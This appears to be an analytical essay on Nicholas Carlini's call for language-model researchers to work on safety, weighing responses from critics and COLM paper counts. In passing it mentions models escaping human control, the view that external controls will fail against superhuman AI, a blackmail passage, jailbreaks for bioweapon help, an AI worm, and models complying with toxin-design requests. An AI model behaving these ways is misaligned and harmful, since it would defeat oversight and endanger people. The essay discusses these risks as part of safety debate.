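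The second future hasn't arrived either, but Carlini's timetable for it runs until late 2027. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. METR's evidence also comes mostly from computer tasks with checkable answers, while Carlini's second future includes machines doing the work of soldiers and construction workers. The past year is therefore strong evidence against an early plateau and weaker evidence for machines that can do everything. By Carlini's reasoning, that is enough to make work on the speculative risks worthwhile.

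### If-then commitments

Carlini can't tell which future is coming, so he writes if-then commitments. He proposed them in March as a bargain between people who disagree about AI, but in this essay he uses them to hold his future self to what he decides now. For example, he supports the open release of LLMs as long as the models can't easily help someone produce something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. If models ever become that dangerous, he has already decided what to do and won't need months to change his mind.

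The example also shows how hard it is to write a good conditional commitment. Somebody has to decide what counts as "easily" before release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the condition comes true after release, keeping the commitment would stop only the next model.

Companies have the same difficulty with their own thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR could not be more definite even after seeing extensive internal data. People who commit to a response in advance don't have to argue about it later, but they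 may still argue about whether the condition for it has been met.

### Extreme benefits and extreme risks

Near the end, Carlini turns to the reasons people give for building LLMs. He quotes Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which predicts that AI will eliminate most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan. Carlini suggests that readers who find the risks fanciful should consider what benefits they expect and whether those benefits are worth the risks.

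Carlini argues that builders justify LLMs by benefits that only a far more capable model could bring, but a model that capable could also do far more harm. Anyone who counts those benefits has therefore already assumed most of what the risks require, and cannot dismiss the risks merely because they sound extreme.

A blogger singled out this passage in *Quoting Nicholas Carlini*, a post that appears on hpc.social, a site for people who work in high-performance computing. The blogger observes that LLM researchers often dismiss the risks as fanciful, although many of the benefits the labs advertise sound just as fanciful. The advice is to decide how "galaxy brain" to be and then apply that standard to both the risks and the benefits.

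That is good advice, but it only sets one standard of evidence for benefits and risks, without assigning weights to them. Suppose the benefits have value B and probability p, while the catastrophe would do harm H and has probability q. Under this argument, a builder should count both pB and qH. Someone who thinks p is 30% and q is 1% can accept that, and so can someone with the numbers reversed. Great capability is also only one of the conditions for each outcome. A cancer drug would still have to pass clinical trials, and a catastrophe would happen only if whatever safeguards exist failed to prevent it.

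A sceptic such as Emily Bender can also be consistent by ignoring both the future cures and the possible extinction, and weighing only today's uses against today's harms. Carlini's argument works on the people he was speaking to in Montreal, but not on her.

### The benefits

Carlini asks readers to weigh the benefits but says very little about them. The essay's only detailed account of them is Amodei's list, which is a forecast.

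The evidence from software is firmer. According to Epoch AI, by May 2026 AI systems seemed able to do some programming tasks that might take a person weeks. These tasks have very precise specifications, so a model can test each attempt and keep improving it. Epoch AI also says that AI systems obviously don't "just work" on every task with practical consequences.

Everything Carlini quotes from Amodei's list would have to be tested on patients. A computer can run many software tests in minutes, but nobody can quickly check whether lifespans have doubled. Success at precisely specified programming tasks is a real benefit, but weak evidence that the cures will follow.

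Carlini gives no numbers for the catastrophes or for the "really good chance" that LLMs will prove very valuable, so readers cannot reconstruct any calculation behind his "I don't know".

### When is a model good enough?

Carlini asks for a yes or no about the whole technology, which is part of the difficulty. The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel asks a narrower question in *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), a post that doesn't mention Carlini. He asks when further improvement stops being worth its cost, including costs to others such as energy use. He compares language models to airliners, which people in the 1960s expected to keep getting faster. Air travel was worth having, but supersonic flight proved too expensive and too loud, and sixty years later most airliners still resemble the Boeing 747.

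Raffel cites estimates that the cost of training the leading models rises about fivefold a year, while the computing power needed to reach any fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. If both trends continued for two years, the leading models would cost 25 times as much to train, and a model as good as today's would need an eighth of the computing power. He doubts that most users would notice the improvement in the leading models, since a model can provide a taco recipe without being able to settle a mathematical conjecture. He suggests putting the effort into shrinking models that are already good enough.

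A mathematician does have a use for a model that settles conjectures. Such a model also breaks the last limit Carlini had thought might hold, that models can't produce new knowledge. So the answer to Raffel's question depends on the use, and a mathematician and a cook would stop at different points. Stopping early would not remove the dangers either. Raffel mentions a recent AI worm, a program that spreads between computers, which apparently runs on a rather mediocre local model with sophisticated software around it. A model good enough for most users may also be good enough for a criminal, and a smaller one costs both less to run.

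## What does the essay ask of researchers, and how did they respond?

Carlini asks researchers to move into safety work. But the people who already worry about AI disagree about which dangers matter, and some think others are wasting their time, so he first tries to show that the two sides belong together.

### The coal plant

In Carlini's comparison with a coal-fired power station, the neighbours who breathe the ash and the distant climate campaigners are natural allies. He imagines their common opponents with signs such as "Breathing ash builds character!" He also notes that the campaigners know only "academically" that the plant is hurting people today.

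The comparison works because burning coal causes both harms, so burning less of it reduces both. Other remedies help only one group, so the two groups can want different things even when they have the same opponent. A chimney filter can catch the soot but let the carbon dioxide through, and the neighbours might then stop objecting. Similarly, training a chatbot to respond better to suicidal teenagers would do little about a future model that escaped human control, and banning the training of more powerful models would not change today's chatbots.

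### Is extinction a distraction?

Some of the writers Carlini discusses have rejected the alliance. In a passage he quotes from *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna write that people working on current harms start from civil and human rights, while people in AI safety start from "fake scenarios". *AI Snake Oil*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, more mildly warns against letting "the bugbear of existential risk" detract from more immediate harms.

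These objections need different answers. If Bender and Hanna are right that the scenarios are fake, any time spent on them is wasted, however many researchers there are. Carlini can answer only that nobody yet knows how capable models will become. Narayanan and Kapoor's sentence is about priorities, and someone who thinks extinction is possible could still agree with it.

Kapoor has since taken back part of the sentence, according to Carlini, who spent about three hours with him and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. Carlini writes that Kapoor said publicly that he regretted the sentence and wished he had not used the word "detract". Second Thoughts' *What I Saw Around The Curve*, an account of an AI conference, also describes a session in which Kapoor and the lead author of *AI 2027* discussed what they agreed on, but the source for the remark is Carlini. Kapoor's regret, as Carlini reports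 it, was about his wording, so he could still think that extinction is unlikely and that present harms are more urgent.

Carlini agrees with some of what Bender and Hanna say. He quotes with approval their remark that nobody needs the paper-clip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that turns the whole world into paper clips, to see that some conditions are unfit for any human being and to start improving them. He also concedes that the complaint about priorities would have merit if there were a fixed number of safety researchers to divide between near-term and long-term harms, but he gives three reasons for rejecting that assumption.

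### Carlini's reasons for working on every harm

Carlini wants people who currently make models more capable to work on safety instead. By his figures for the Montreal conference, moving a tenth of them would increase the number working on safety by about 40%. He isn't trying to move researchers between near-term and long-term harms.

This is a good answer to a complaint about researchers, but Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint also applies to public attention, which is harder to expand. A legislature has limited days for hearings on AI, and a day spent on extinction can't be spent on faulty software that scores job applicants. New recruits would also have to choose a harm to work on, so the same argument would start again about how they should use their time.

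Carlini's next reason is that researchers are not interchangeable. He says he couldn't do work of similar quality on an arbitrary problem. For instance, he won't write papers about the job market, and he doesn't know how to do effective research on misalignment. He thinks researchers should choose between near-term harms and long-term risks according to their skills.

This is in some tension with his recruiting, since there would be no point in asking capabilities researchers to change subject if they really couldn't. Carlini's own career suggests how far people can move. Two or three years before the essay, he spent almost all his time on attacks such as adversarial examples, data poisoning and model stealing. He now spends about half of it on risks he would once have called science fiction. But the work he describes is still security work. He measures how well LLMs can automate attacks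 on software, and he looks for ways to stop jailbreaks that would let someone use a model to help make a biological weapon. Experienced researchers can evidently move to a neighbouring problem. Students who have not yet specialised can choose almost any subject, and will probably choose one with supervisors and jobs.

Carlini says that even with a fixed number of researchers, progress against any one harm currently helps against the others. He expects exceptions later and gives an example. Some people who fear extinction would like every computer chip to report what it is computing to a government authority, so that nobody could secretly train a dangerous model. Carlini says this is entirely reasonable if you expect everybody to die, and "extremely heavy-handed" otherwise. It would also give governments a new means of surveillance, which is one of the harms he lists. He thinks the world is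 so far from doing even sensible things that such conflicts can wait.

A week before he published the essay, Carlini had helped produce a test of this claim. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three authors of *AI 2027*. Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft, which the others revised. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where he, Kapoor, one of the *AI 2027* authors and others looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

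The five authors agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems. They want independent auditors to evaluate the most advanced models during and after training, and they want stronger protection for whistleblowers. They also want governments to build enough expertise to follow the industry, and to watch for any company making very rapid progress in secret.

An auditor with a legal right to examine a model could test whether it encourages suicidal users and whether it helps with biological weapons. An employee who knows that a company has ignored either problem needs the same protection from being fired. Carlini's claim is convincing for measures like these, but less so for technical fixes, which are what most of his audience would produce. A program that blocks questions about viruses does nothing for a lonely teenager, except perhaps by teaching the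 company something about building such programs.

The agreement is also mostly limited to the years before "strong AGI", defined as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan think external controls will help manage AI systems. The *AI 2027* authors agree about weaker systems but expect these controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so they consider it extremely important to solve misalignment itself. When the statement appeared, their median estimates for the arrival of strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. If they are right, researchers will have to choose between the two approaches fairly soon. Bender and Hanna, whose objection is more basic, are not among the statement's authors.

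Carlini counts both misuse and concentration of power as harms, but efforts to reduce them may conflict sooner than he suggests. Stopping people from downloading a powerful model makes it harder to misuse, but it also leaves more control with the few companies that run such models. Carlini's if-then commitment to support open release until models become too dangerous only postpones the choice between the two harms.

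### "You made the problem"

Two months before Montreal, Carlini gave a keynote at CRYPTO, a cryptography conference. Afterwards a cryptographer asked why he was trying to recruit people who hadn't made the problem and only wanted to work on their "nicely scoped math proofs". Carlini admits he has no great counterargument. But he told the language-model researchers, "You made the problem, it's your job to fix it."

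Blame is a weak basis for the request. Many people in the room had probably contributed very little to ChatGPT, and having helped to cause a problem doesn't make a person good at solving it. Carlini makes a better argument near the end of the essay, where he writes that if things have gone badly in five years, it will be because too few people thought about the risks, not because too few worked on making language models better. That argument doesn't depend on who caused the problem, and he could have given it to the cryptographer.

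To show how few people were thinking about the risks, Carlini skimmed the papers at the conference. He estimated that about 80% were about making language models better and about 20% were on something adjacent to safety, if he was "really, really generous". A stricter count put the safety share at around 10%. He found about the same breakdown for 2024. Megagon Labs' *COLM 2025 Highlights & Research Direction* reports 418 accepted papers, so his percentages correspond to roughly 334 papers on improving models and 42 to 84 on safety.

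The generous version of his count has no category for papers that do neither, but papers.cool's *COLM.2025*, an online index of the conference, lists some. Shubhra Mishra and two co-authors trace how mathematical skills develop while a model trains. They aim to understand training, which might later help people make models better or safer. Skyler Hallinan and colleagues show how to tell, from a model's output alone, whether it probably saw a particular text in training. This could expose copyright infringement or leaks of private data, and it belongs to a line of research that Carlini once worked on. Whether it counts as safety depends on how broadly safety is defined. But no plausible way of sorting such papers would bring the two sides of the count anywhere near equal.

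Conference papers are also an imperfect measure of effort, because companies do both safety and capabilities work that they never publish. A count of the main conference papers would miss COLM's workshop on the capabilities and safety of AI agents, which opened with a keynote by Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who now works on safety.

Carlini asked for a significantly higher share of papers on risks, harms or safety at the next conference. As "homework", he asked the audience to decide what they would do differently. He also asked them to think seriously about their papers' ethics statements, preferably before finishing the research.

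Carlini warns that researchers could otherwise leave a legacy like that of the many scientists who worked on improving nicotine and cigarettes in the 1950s. He doesn't want such a legacy, and he says that people can do really good science that is bad for people.

The comparison is harsher than Carlini's own verdict on LLMs, which he thinks might prove very valuable. Hardly anyone would now say that about cigarettes. The comparison works better as a warning that people can do careful research for years without asking what it is for. It could also be turned against Carlini's own work. In the 1950s tobacco companies promoted filter cigarettes, which reassured smokers without making smoking safe. A critic could argue that safety research inside an AI company also makes people more comfortable with a product they ought to refuse. Carlini would presumably reply that his research finds real faults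 and that he joined Anthropic partly because it would let him publish them. But moving people from capabilities to safety doesn't by itself settle whether the product is worth making.

### Responses to the talk

Michelle Ding, a researcher at Brown University, heard the talk and wrote the most substantial criticism of it. In her reflections for CNTR, she says that Carlini's call for mutual understanding is a nice sentiment but falsely assumes that the two camps have equal funding and support. She argues that billionaires who benefit from LLMs pay for research on existential risk "under the mask of responsible development", while the US administration's funding cuts fall disproportionately on the universities and civil society groups that do much of the sociotechnical research.

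Ding's only funding figure is for her own side. In October 2025, ten philanthropic leaders, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative meant to give people a stake in the future of AI. She gives no total for either camp, so her piece doesn't establish how large the funding gap is. As evidence of political support, she quotes Anthropic's statement that many of its recommendations matched the administration's AI plan. That statement is better evidence about one company in 2025 than about a whole research field, and by June 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the same administration over export controls.

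If she is right about the gap, Carlini's three reasons do little to close it, and he doesn't discuss how research is funded. Recruiting from capabilities research would take nobody away from sociotechnical work, but the recruits would need salaries, and many would choose which harm to study according to who would pay them. His point about skills helps even less. Although an economist can't become a virologist by next year, foundations can move next year's grants from one subject to another, and over a decade those grants determine which specialists exist.

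If progress on any harm helps with the others, then people who fear extinction should lose very little if money moves to sociotechnical research. On that premise, Carlini has good reason to support Ding's demand, or at least no strong reason to resist it. He could have told the better-funded camp to share its money, which would have done more to ally the two camps than asking them to be friendly.

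In her best-known line, on who gets to define the problem, Ding writes, "People who have to imagine dystopias are not living in them." Carlini half concedes this when he says that the climate campaigners don't live beside the plant. But the campaigners are right about the climate, so distance from today's harms doesn't prove that the future harms people fear are imaginary. Ding also has a point about method. She wants researchers to work with the communities that AI already harms, and she objects to the easier practice of using LLMs to evaluate other LLMs or to stand in for human participants. Carlini tells researchers to ask which problems they are suited to, but they could answer that conscientiously without speaking to anyone their work is supposed to protect.

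Another reflection from Brown, CNTR's *We Can’t Lose Focus!* (2025), makes a similar complaint about the conference as a whole, without naming Carlini. It describes a session where the presenter asked who thought AI would *not* replace all the important economic aspects of society. Only the author's hand went up, and the presenter replied that the talk probably wasn't for them. The author lists harms that research on future risks does not address, such as biased models in policing, and urges researchers to campaign for enforceable laws. Some people at COLM evidently considered extinction a distraction, whether or not Kapoor still stands by his sentence.

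Jaechul Roh, the researcher who had come to present attacks on audio models, wrote for UMass AISec a couple of months after the talk that it had made him rethink what counts as a realistic threat. Researchers in his field often test whether they can get a model to explain how to build a bomb. Roh still thinks such tests matter, but after hearing Carlini discuss the lawsuits over vulnerable users, he suspects they miss the more common ways people come to harm. He now wants more attention to long, ordinary-looking conversations in which a model gradually influences someone's decisions, emotions or beliefs.

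Roh's thinking therefore moved towards harms that are already happening, while Carlini's work has moved towards speculative ones. This gives some support to Carlini's claim that the camps can learn from each other, since Carlini spends half his time on far-off risks and still made Roh think harder about present ones. But Roh was already studying how to attack models, and Ding was already concerned with their effects on communities, so neither was the kind of capabilities researcher Carlini had hoped to recruit. Some capabilities researchers may have changed their plans without writing a blog post about it.

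### Responses to the text

Some bloggers responded briefly to the written essay. Willison (2025) posted the passage on blackmail without comment the day after publication. The blogger on hpc.social who picked out the passage on extreme benefits called the whole article "well worth reading". Neither took up the essay's request to researchers.

### The next conference

By October 2026 COLM had roughly doubled in size. It accepted 856 of 2,939 submissions, according to Klinger (2026) in *Conference Report*. If the share of safety papers had stayed at Carlini's estimate, there would have been between 86 and 171 of them, about twice as many as in Montreal. But the number of papers on making models better would also have roughly doubled, and Carlini had asked for a higher share of safety papers.

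Paper titles give a rough idea of whether the share of safety research rose. Of the first 93 papers in Hugging Face's list of the 2026 programme, about eight have titles that are plainly about safety, and about twenty qualify on a generous reading that includes bias, privacy and watermarks for AI-written text. That is 9% and 22%, almost the same as Carlini's 10% and 20%. The first 93 papers are not a random sample, and even if they were, the true share on the generous reading could be anywhere from about 14% to 31%. So there could easily have been a modest increase, though a large one is less likely. This was also an early test, since some of the papers were online months before Carlini spoke.

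A few of the new papers are close to what he asked for. Shu Quan and colleagues, whose abstract appears in papers.cool's *COLM.2026*, tested 32 LLMs with 631 requests to design toxins. Most of the models freely complied. The predicted danger of their answers depended mainly on how well the models could generate biological sequences, and much less on their safety training. A model's refusal rate was also a poor guide to the risk. The researchers then built a classifier that substantially reduced the predicted danger while leaving legitimate uses intact.
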